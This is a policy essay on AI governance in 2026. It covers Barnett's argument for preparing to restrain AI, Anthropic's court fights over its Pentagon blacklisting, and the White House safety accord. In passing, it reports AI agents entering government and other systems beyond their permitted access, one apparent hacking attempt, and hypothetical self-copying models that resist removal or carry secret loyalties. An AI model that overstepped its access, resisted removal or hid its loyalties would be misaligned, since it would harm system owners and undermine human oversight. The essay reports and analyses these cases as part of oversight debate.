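Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (August 2026) argues that a government that is bad at regulating AI today may act too late if it waits to improve before doing anything drastic. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But his paper is about whether governments could stop AI later if they decided they had to, and it doesn't assume that they should stop it now.

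Under the plan he considers, governments would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power and put all large clusters of AI chips in monitored data centres. They would also restrict research that makes powerful models cheaper to train, and let rival countries check that they were complying. People could keep using existing models.

The plan concentrates on training because training a model is much easier to detect than using one. A developer may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone who has the finished model can run it on a few.

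For now, most AI computing power is in fairly few large data centres, and a few factories make nearly all the advanced chips, so inspectors would know roughly where to look. Barnett expects chips to become harder to find as companies sell them to more buyers, smugglers move them across borders and armies put them in secret sites. A government that expected a ban might also stockpile chips.

Better training methods would weaken the plan even if no chip went missing. He cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and inspectors can't find clusters of fewer than 100. Developers could then train the model in secret once they had cut the computing power it needs by a factor of 1,000. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, that takes

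*log(1,000) ÷ log(g)* years.

The answer is about 6.3 years if *g* is 3, but 1.7 years if *g* is 60. Faster chips would shorten both periods. New ways to train one model across many small, distant clusters could also shorten them, and AI companies are publishing research on these methods.

If somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model, governments will have a much harder problem. The largest downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model is gone, so a country could delete a dangerous model and still fail to convince its rivals. If the model could do AI research, restricting human research would no longer achieve much. If it could copy itself to new servers and resist removal, even shutting down large parts of the internet might not be enough.

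Politics could also end governments' chance to act. Businesses and voters may come to depend on AI, and AI companies will have more money for lobbying. A war between the United States and China would make it nearly impossible to agree on inspections, though the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on their nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

Barnett lists 15 ways to lose control of the situation and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, all of them technical, such as progress in training methods or the release of a dangerous model. Three of the four he calls reversible are political: the companies' influence, countries' refusal to allow inspections, and weak enforcement. By this account, a government that is too weak to control developers now can become stronger later, but it may not be able to undo what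 they do in the meantime.

Governments' ineptitude is then a reason to start earlier. If officials will need five years to learn how to track chips and inspect data centres, they have to begin five years before they need those skills. They can't wait for a clear signal either, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows before training a model what it will be able to do.

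He recommends measures that would not stop anyone from developing AI and that he thinks would cost fairly little now. Governments would track AI chips, fund ways to monitor their use, and make companies report their models' capabilities and any incidents. They would also encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and begin sharing information with China.

The argument is weaker if training methods improve at anything near its own fastest estimate, because tracking chips would then preserve the option of restraint for less than two years. To keep that option longer, governments would have to restrict research, and Barnett accepts that they would probably need to do so if they wanted restraint to last more than a few months. He suggests interviewing researchers regularly about their work, which is far more intrusive than keeping a register of chips. Even if governments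 adopt the easier measures, they might never be willing to use the option these preserve, because using it would be so burdensome.

### Acting early or waiting

In 1980 the writer David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling any new technology. While the technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is difficult. Barnett mainly worries about acting too late, but there is also a serious case against acting too soon.

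Early rules may target the wrong things. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models later. By mid-2025, developers had trained more than 30 models above the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, so exceeding it is no longer exceptional. A government that waits can learn from better tests and real accidents. Its citizens also get the benefits of AI sooner, and if the danger turns out to be small, the government avoids creating a bureaucracy that would be hard to close.

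Powers granted early can also remain after they are no longer needed. Barnett suggests that new chips should have to confirm their location to work. That would help inspectors, but a government that controlled the system might be able to switch off an opponent's computers. Someone who fears a coup by a head of state more than a runaway AI could reasonably refuse to build the system until the need for it was clearer.

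As with SB 1047, the case for waiting applies more strongly to detailed safety rules than to finding out what companies have built and where the chips are. Waiting is sensible only if something useful happens in the meantime, and a government that collects no information won't know much more at the end.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) suggests a way to prepare without first agreeing on the danger. Developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans with a public registry, stating what they would do in particular emergencies and what would make them act. The registry could then find gaps and conflicts before an emergency. Nuclear and public health authorities have similar systems, but developed them over decades, partly by learning from disasters, and Mengesha thinks AI may not allow time for that.

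Mengesha also cites experiments in which people contribute money to avoid a shared catastrophe. When the players don't know how much money is needed, cooperation collapses, even among people who want to cooperate. This is a problem for *The Closing Window*, because the lack of a visible point of no return gives governments a good reason to act early but also makes them less likely to do so.

A rough calculation shows what the two sides have to disagree about. Let *q* be the chance that governments will eventually need to restrain AI, *w* the chance that waiting would make this impossible, *s* the chance that a prepared government would succeed, and *L* the loss it would then prevent. Preparing now is worthwhile if

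*q × w × s × L > C*

where *C* is the cost of preparing, including the risk of abuse. Suppose *q* is 5 percent, *w* is 20 percent, *s* is 25 percent and *L* is $5 trillion. The left-hand side comes to $12.5 billion, or 125 times the yearly budget that Obernolte suggested for the American centre. These numbers are invented, but someone who wants to wait has to think that at least one of them is far too high or that preparing would cost more than this.

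Government ineptitude mainly lowers *s*, the chance of success. Even if *s* were only 1 percent, preparing would be worth $500 million, 50 times what the American centre gets each year. So ineptitude alone is a poor reason to spend so little. The risk of abuse is a better reason, and it depends on who would hold the information and the powers. A chip register would be safer if it were run by an agency with its own legal mandate and a duty to report to Congress than if it were run from the White House, but the American centre has been moving closer to the White House.

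## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US government tried to cut Anthropic off from much of its business after the company refused to drop two limits on the military's use of its AI model, Claude. Some observers concluded that no company should be able to tell an elected government how to fight. Others thought the government's response showed why it should not have more power over AI.

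### How a contract dispute became a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets with no person involved. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon did with Claude and had no technical way to enforce these limits, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

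In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei thought Claude was too unreliable to run autonomous weapons. He also objected to surveillance that the law already allows. In a statement quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he noted that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

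According to the radio station WFMD, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal. If so, the two limits should have been easy to accept. The Pentagon's best answer is that a supplier shouldn't decide what the limits mean. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, asked what counts as autonomous or defensive, and who would settle the hard cases. But Parnell's assurance doesn't resolve Amodei's objection, because if buying personal records is legal, a contract for "all lawful uses" lets the Pentagon analyse them with Claude.

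Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. Then, after the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, an Anthropic official discussed the operation with an executive at Palantir, a defence software company. The executive thought the official disapproved and told the Pentagon. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

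On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. That night OpenAI said it had agreed to supply its own models for classified work.

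Hegseth's boycott could have destroyed Anthropic, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google run its models in their data centres and also have Pentagon contracts. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and said he thought they were "very close".

### What the designation does in law

Hegseth relied on two laws. One, section 3252, dates from the defence bill for 2011, when Congress worried that foreign suppliers might plant malicious code in military systems. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. He must first determine in writing that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, and he must tell Congress which ones he considered. Section 3252 gives him no power over civilian agencies or contractors' unrelated business.

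The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly. It covers the danger that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the court's opinion. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under the 2018 law, so on 9 March Anthropic sued there as well as in California.

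### Two courts, two answers

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. The judges weighed a financial loss to one company against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk reported that defence contractors therefore couldn't use Claude in Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and that civilian agencies could keep buying it.

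Lin gave her full ruling on 27 August. The government's entire case for the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, who feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government offered no evidence in reply, but argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version. Lin answered that many suppliers could do the same, and that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it.

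Judge Lin concluded that Anthropic stood out only because it had questioned the Pentagon and criticised it in public. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin ruled that officials had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing and gone beyond what section 3252 allows. The government conceded that Hegseth's boycott had no legal basis. Anthropic lost only on its claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* that the government planned to appeal.

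On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but that the law applies to what a company does to its product, whatever its reasons. Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. Katsas also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant the law to stop deceitful sabotage and not to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

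The two courts disagree less than their results suggest. Katsas's majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which is the narrower law. On free speech, the courts were judging different government actions. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term is enough to explain why the Pentagon would remove Claude from its own systems, but not why the agency that oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to stop using Claude, or why Amazon couldn't do business with Anthropic. Still, Michael's complaints about the press in his memo are awkward for the majority, because they suggest that Anthropic's speech mattered even to the narrower decision.

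The majority's reading of "manipulate" would also cover many companies, because every AI developer shapes its models' behaviour through training and most train them to refuse some requests. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November 2026, and nobody had reported a settlement.

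The Pentagon's underlying worry is reasonable. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a vital supplier keeps some control over lawful uses of its product. A supplier could also build in the kind of hidden loyalty that Forethought fears. Lin accepted that the Pentagon's tests were good enough largely because the government presented no evidence that they weren't.

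But that danger exists with every supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. OpenAI's models are just as opaque as Anthropic's. A company planning sabotage would also be foolish to announce its objections beforehand. Better testing of every supplier's models would protect the military more than excluding Anthropic.

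### Does winning an election make a government a fitter holder?

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, starts from Amodei's remark in January that selling advanced chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson argues, a company that controls it and sets terms for the military is building a rival centre of power, and no state will tolerate that. In his view, if Anthropic doesn't accept a subordinate position, the government will destroy it or remove Amodei. He says his argument, that the people with guns won't let a San Francisco executive decide, is more basic than the argument from democracy, which he also thinks is a good one.

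This prediction is plausible, especially given Amodei's own forecasts. If he expects a data centre full of Nobel-level minds, he should also expect the Pentagon to take an interest. But the prediction doesn't justify what Hegseth did, because a government can have a motive to crush a rival without being right to do so. Thompson himself calls the designation extreme and admits that current models don't rival the US military. And if Anthropic had given in, the rival power that worries him would still exist. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, but if its AI becomes as powerful as nuclear weapons, the company will still control it.

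Thompson's support for open models, which anyone can download, fits badly with his argument. He thinks the best defence against AI is more AI, so spreading it widely is safer than leaving it with a few companies. That may be right for today's models, but if AI really is comparable to nuclear weapons, open models would create far more rival centres of power than Anthropic could.

The economics writer Noah Smith reaches a similar conclusion in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He argues that a state needs a monopoly on force, because it can't make laws or protect anyone if it can't overpower every private group on its territory. That is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs. If Anthropic alone had a superintelligence that obeyed it, Amodei would be "Emperor of Earth", and if several companies had one, a handful of warlords would rule the world.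 Smith, who is a friend of Amodei's and dislikes Hegseth's methods, says AI companies must either submit to the state or try to overthrow it.

He is right that no company should hold such power. But a monopoly on force doesn't require every supplier to sell the state whatever it wants. If a company declines to build a missile, the army is no weaker as long as it can buy missiles elsewhere. A third option for superintelligence is for the state to stop anyone, including itself, from building it.

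Smith also assumes that the state's monopoly will stay under somebody's control. Autonomous weapons, one of the two uses Anthropic wouldn't allow, could replace the soldiers who might refuse an illegal order. By nonplus's estimate, most of the risk that a few people seize power through AI involves a head of government.

An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide when the country fights and with what, because voters can remove a president who chooses badly and they didn't elect Amodei. But voters can't punish the misuse of a surveillance programme they don't know about. "All lawful uses" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because the executive usually interprets the law first. Thompson recalls that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, was "aggressive and creative" in deciding what surveillance was legal.

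Congress is also elected, and the executive partly bypassed it. Hegseth sent six identical letters about the designation to congressional committees, but he left out the discussion of less intrusive measures that section 3252 requires. If democratic accountability is the reason to prefer the government, he should at least have given Congress that discussion.

### Check or veto?

Anthropic's refusal looks most like a veto in Michael's account of the December meeting. If an officer had to phone a company for permission during an attack, the company would have a say in military operations, which would be a bad arrangement even if the company always gave the right answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits. Michael's account describes a possible exception to those limits, which suggests that Anthropic was trying to be flexible but proposed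 a bad way of doing it.

The contract's ordinary terms were much less intrusive. The Pentagon had accepted them freely and could leave. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, and Hegseth told him other suppliers had never raised such concerns. For a time Anthropic was the only leading AI company whose models the military could use in classified work, which gave it more leverage than most contractors have. It lost that position within hours of the deadline.

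How much a refusal protects the public therefore depends on what the other companies do. Suppose the government wants something improper and there are four suppliers, each with an even chance of refusing. If they decide independently, all four will refuse only about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). The chance that all four refuse is even lower once they have seen what happened to the first one that refused. Forethought's advice to buy from several suppliers is still good, but having several suppliers also makes it easier for a government to find one that will agree.

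One company's refusal can still do some good by making the argument public and giving Congress time to act. If Anthropic had quietly signed, few Americans would have heard that their government can buy their location records and analyse them with AI.

Not every executive will have good judgement. One Noahpinion reader sided with Amodei but had disliked it when Elon Musk decided who could use Starlink, his satellite internet service, and so in effect ran his own foreign policy. People who admire Anthropic's refusal might feel differently about a chief executive who won't let the military use his model to defend an ally he dislikes. A refusal is safest when the company announces it before signing a contract and the government remains free to buy elsewhere. Anthropic's refusal met those conditions fairly well, but Musk would not meet them if he cut off a service in the middle of a war.

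### Incompetence, abuse or ordinary bargaining?

Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047 who proposed private regulators for AI, wrote the best-known criticism of the Pentagon, an essay called "Clawed". In the passages that Noahpinion quotes, he concedes that it is probably unwise for the military to accept policy limits from a contractor, although both the Biden and Trump administrations had done so. But he argues that the Pentagon could have cancelled the contract and explained why. By threatening Anthropic's other business instead, he says, it told every company in America to deal on the government's terms or be ruined. Ball considers this an attack on private property and one more sign that the American republic is dying.

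He is right to distinguish cancelling a contract from ruining a company. Any customer can threaten to leave as a bargaining tactic, but Hegseth threatened to make other customers leave as well, and only a government can do that. Before Lin stepped in, more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers had contacted it with concerns about the designation, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the measures stayed in force.

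Ball overstates some of the law when he says that the government may use the designation only against firms that foreign adversaries control. Section 3252 does require an "adversary", but the D.C. Circuit has since read the 2018 law to cover anyone. The talk of a dying republic also looks premature, since a judge suspended the broadest measures within a month and the government complied enough for civilian agencies to keep using Claude. But Anthropic could afford to fight in two courts at once, and a start-up might have given in before any judge considered the case.

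The Pentagon also handled the dispute incompetently. Michael finished his memo one working day after Hegseth had announced its conclusion. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. In a single meeting, Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic both as essential to national security and as a danger to it. The Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months after calling it an unacceptable risk. By April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the NSA was using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had blacklisted the company.

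Officials still disagreed in September. A senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

The contradictions make more sense if the aim was to frighten Anthropic and other companies. Lin thought the government would probably have made a quiet deal after punishing the company in public. That explains why Michael called Anthropic a hostile party on 2 March and told its chief executive two days later that they were close to agreement. The D.C. Circuit's majority did not see retaliation in the narrower exclusion, so the courts haven't settled the question. But the government-wide ban and the boycott went well beyond what the Pentagon needed to protect its own systems, and they look like abuse.

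The Pentagon's incompetence partly protected Anthropic from that abuse. Missing paperwork helped Anthropic win in California, and a more careful department might have won more often. In the D.C. Circuit case, the Pentagon sent Anthropic its evidence on 19 March, considered the company's reply and rejected it on 3 June. The majority held that this made the earlier lack of notice harmless.

### Does the episode count against regulating AI?

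The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that broad AI safety powers would give a government like this one more tools for abuse. He and Ball both joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse also lists supporting briefs from people and groups that rarely agree about government, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Cato Institute, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

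Michael's memo is good evidence for Patel's view. In it, Michael warned that AI models are opaque, that they might contain "hidden biases or backdoors", and that their behaviour could "drift". Safety researchers worry about the same things. An official with the power to block any model that posed an unreasonable risk could have cited these concerns against Anthropic, and a court might have found it hard to disagree.

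Hegseth relied on two procurement laws that Congress had passed before anyone was selling chatbots to the Pentagon, along with the president's control over federal purchasing. None of these powers came from an AI safety law, so refusing to pass safety laws would have left them all in place. The useful question about any new law is how much it would add to what a hostile official can already do. A licence that officials could refuse for vague reasons would add far more than a duty to publish test results, because officials could use it to stop a company from selling to anyone.

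The two court cases also show the danger of vague wording. The same official made both designations on the same day, for much the same reasons. The designation that depended on a narrow definition, which required an adversary and sabotage, failed, while the one that depended on a broad definition survived. The wording may not be the only reason, since different judges decided the cases and Lin also had constitutional grounds for her ruling. But the D.C. Circuit's majority accepted her conclusions about the narrower definition, which suggests that the wording mattered and that a law can restrain an official who wants to abuse it.

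This also bears on Smith's second proposal, that governments should start treating AI agents as weapons, because an angry teenager might soon be able to use one to order a deadly virus from a laboratory. He compares them to cars, which are dangerous but useful enough that the public is allowed to drive them, and he expects governments to act only after an attack. His fear is reasonable, but if the government licensed AI agents as it licenses weapons, it could have refused Anthropic a licence in February. Such a system would need a short list of specific dangers, written reasons for decisions and a quick appeal to a judge, and the defence secretary shouldn't run it.

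The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author trust neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon. That seems a sound starting point, since nothing obliges Anthropic to keep its two limits or the next defence secretary to be more restrained than Hegseth. Distrusting both is a reason to give the decision to someone else. Thompson, though hostile to Anthropic, wants new laws and stronger oversight to deal with AI surveillance, and Amodei complained that the law hadn't caught up. If Congress barred agencies from using AI to compile files on Americans without a warrant, the limit would apply to OpenAI's models as well as Claude, and no company would have to risk its business to defend it.

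## The White House accord of September 2026

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had used several federal government websites in ways it had not expected. Four days later OpenAI and five other companies signed an accord with President Trump, promising to monitor their models and hire outside auditors. The accord, the US government's main response to a run of such accidents, left the companies to police themselves.

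### OpenAI's agents on government websites

The agents had collected public information from two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no sign that they had used SEC accounts or changed anything, as Huamani and Burke reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a crude hack on a Department of Education website. The attempt failed, and the department saw no effect on its site or databases.

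Transluce made part of this discovery from data on the open web and reported it to OpenAI. It also found rogue activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at websites in five states, though it couldn't clearly attribute all of that to OpenAI. OpenAI did not know about the incidents when they happened, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026), and Altman admitted that the company had been slower to disclose AI incidents than it would have liked. Former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might intrude on government systems, according to DiMolfetta's *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (2026).

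This is easy to exaggerate, since most of the activity that OpenAI had reviewed was ordinary research, in which agents read government pages because those pages are reliable sources. Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face was still the most severe event the company had seen. The worrying part is that OpenAI didn't know what its own agents were doing, and that an outside lab could find some of it without inside access.

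Anthropic and Meta had the same problem as OpenAI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during evaluations, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident of its own. Half of the companies that signed the accord had therefore recently admitted that their models had gone beyond their permitted access.

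### What the six companies promised

The administration already had a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supported an executive order of 2 June, but kept the framework confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. Trump did publish the accord, posting one page of text and one of signatures on Truth Social, his social network.

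The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed, and Elon Musk signed for xAI. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, whose chief executive, Altman, was speaking at the company's developer conference that day. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The title, "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", is misleading. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that the accord uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. Its commitments apply to the models that companies are training and selling now, and don't become stricter if a model surpasses people.

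webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text, which sets out "four layers of controls and audits". The first is monitoring. A company has to track its models' capabilities and alignment during both training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and make sure that they don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team then checks that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well. Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

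The auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A company that planned to review its agents' internet use once a month could pass by doing so, even if monthly reviews were far too infrequent. The state laws that let developers write their own safety frameworks have the same weakness. A good auditor might still tell the directors that a control was inadequate, but the accord doesn't make that part of the auditor's job.

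The accord also doesn't require anyone to show the auditor's findings to the public or to a government agency. They go to the company's own directors, which could still be useful. Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the New York Times story about OpenAI executives dismissing employees' safety warnings happened to come out on the day of the signing. A board committee would give such employees someone above the executives to report to. But OpenAI's board could do little in 2023 when the staff and investors opposed it. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who displease him.

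The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no means of enforcement, and no agency can fine a company for breaking its promises. A company that lied to investors about its compliance might be sued, but only under laws that predate the accord. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but did not say when or what would persuade them.

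The accord also does very little about concentration of power. If a chief executive had a model trained to be secretly loyal to him, the model would be operating as he intended. An internal team that he could dismiss might be afraid to report the loyalty, and outside auditors would have no instructions to look for it.

### The first deadlines

*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Clayton's task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, also includes the vice president and the Treasury secretary. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published the deadlines that the Force had agreed with the companies. The published list has SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in place of xAI.

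Each company has committed to forming an internal team to monitor safety, hiring an outside auditor and announcing a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for auditors to finish any work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

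The December deadlines should be easy to meet. Large developers already employ people who work on safety, so a company could comply by giving some of them a new title. OpenAI broke up its preparedness team in August and would now need something similar. Hiring an auditor is a bigger change, but the auditors could arrive a month before there are minimum standards to check companies against. They might spend that month helping to write the standards, which would improve the standards but leave the auditors judging their own work.

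How much the audits reveal will depend on what the companies let auditors see and disclose. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its assessment had more than one plausible interpretation, and outsiders can't interpret it themselves. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several organisations, who would report incidents and have access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. That is considerably better than the accord's minimum, though Anthropic could withdraw the offer.

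One of the Force's vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo calling Anthropic a supply chain risk. He attended the meeting with the companies where the deadlines were set. Anthropic signed the accord four days after a federal appeals court upheld its exclusion from Pentagon systems. It has long supported audits, so it may well have wanted to sign, but it also had good reason not to offend the White House further.

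### Should the companies police themselves?

The best argument for the accord is its speed. If the companies keep to their dates, all six will have outside auditors about three months after signing, while Illinois's audit requirement, the first by any state, doesn't take effect until 2028. Trump also didn't have to persuade Congress. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and their engineers know far more than legislators do about which controls have stopped working.

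Supporters can add that the accord creates no new bureaucracy, so there is no licensing office for established companies to capture and no new legal power for an official to use against a company he dislikes. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, this is a real advantage. Basu reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But the public will never read the reports, so they give it little reason to be more confident.

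Critics object that the companies are policing themselves and that no public body can punish them. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a Newsweek commentary which argued that morality is perhaps the last word anyone would associate with corporate boardrooms. That is unfair to the executives who do take the danger seriously. A better reason to doubt the accord is that even a sincere executive will find the promise hardest to keep when a rival is about to release a better model, and nothing in the accord makes the rival wait. Dario Amodei signed but told reporters that it was only "a start".

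The accidents of 2026 also suggest that hired auditors aren't enough. Transluce was able to study traces that OpenAI's agents had left on the open web without needing the company's permission, while a hired auditor depends on the company for access and payment. The accord doesn't protect employees who talk to auditors, which matters more now that OpenAI has dismissed three of its safety researchers.

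Still, the accord is a modest improvement on what Washington would otherwise have done that autumn, which was probably nothing, since Trump opposed new safety rules. It would become harmful if the administration treated it as a substitute for the state laws it has been trying to override, because those laws have penalties.

### The proposal to limit how capable AI becomes

The accord sets out how companies should monitor their models but does not limit what they build. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on such limits. Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, writing that people should limit superintelligence's capability relative to their own. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before exceeding each limit, a developer would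 have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. In a passage quoted in Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026), they warned that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. This is close to Anthony Aguirre's argument about control inversion, and it is remarkable coming from people who are trying to build the technology.

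Their suggested measure is perplexity, which gauges how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) explains. If a model gives the correct next word a probability *p*, its loss on that word is −ln *p*. Averaging over a long text gives the model's loss, *L*, and its perplexity is

*e^L*

A model that always gave the correct word a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would score 1. A lower score therefore means a more capable model, and a limit would forbid developers from going below a certain score.

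Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of announcing no limits at all. Downes is right if each developer can pass a limit by judging for itself that its safeguards work, but the limit could be strict if developers had to prove this to somebody else.

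A company that took the first limit seriously might also have to stop soon. Altman and Brockman think this limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December that monitoring is already getting harder.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed Pachocki's contribution, published Anthropic's own loss figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. But he sees three problems with using loss as a limit.

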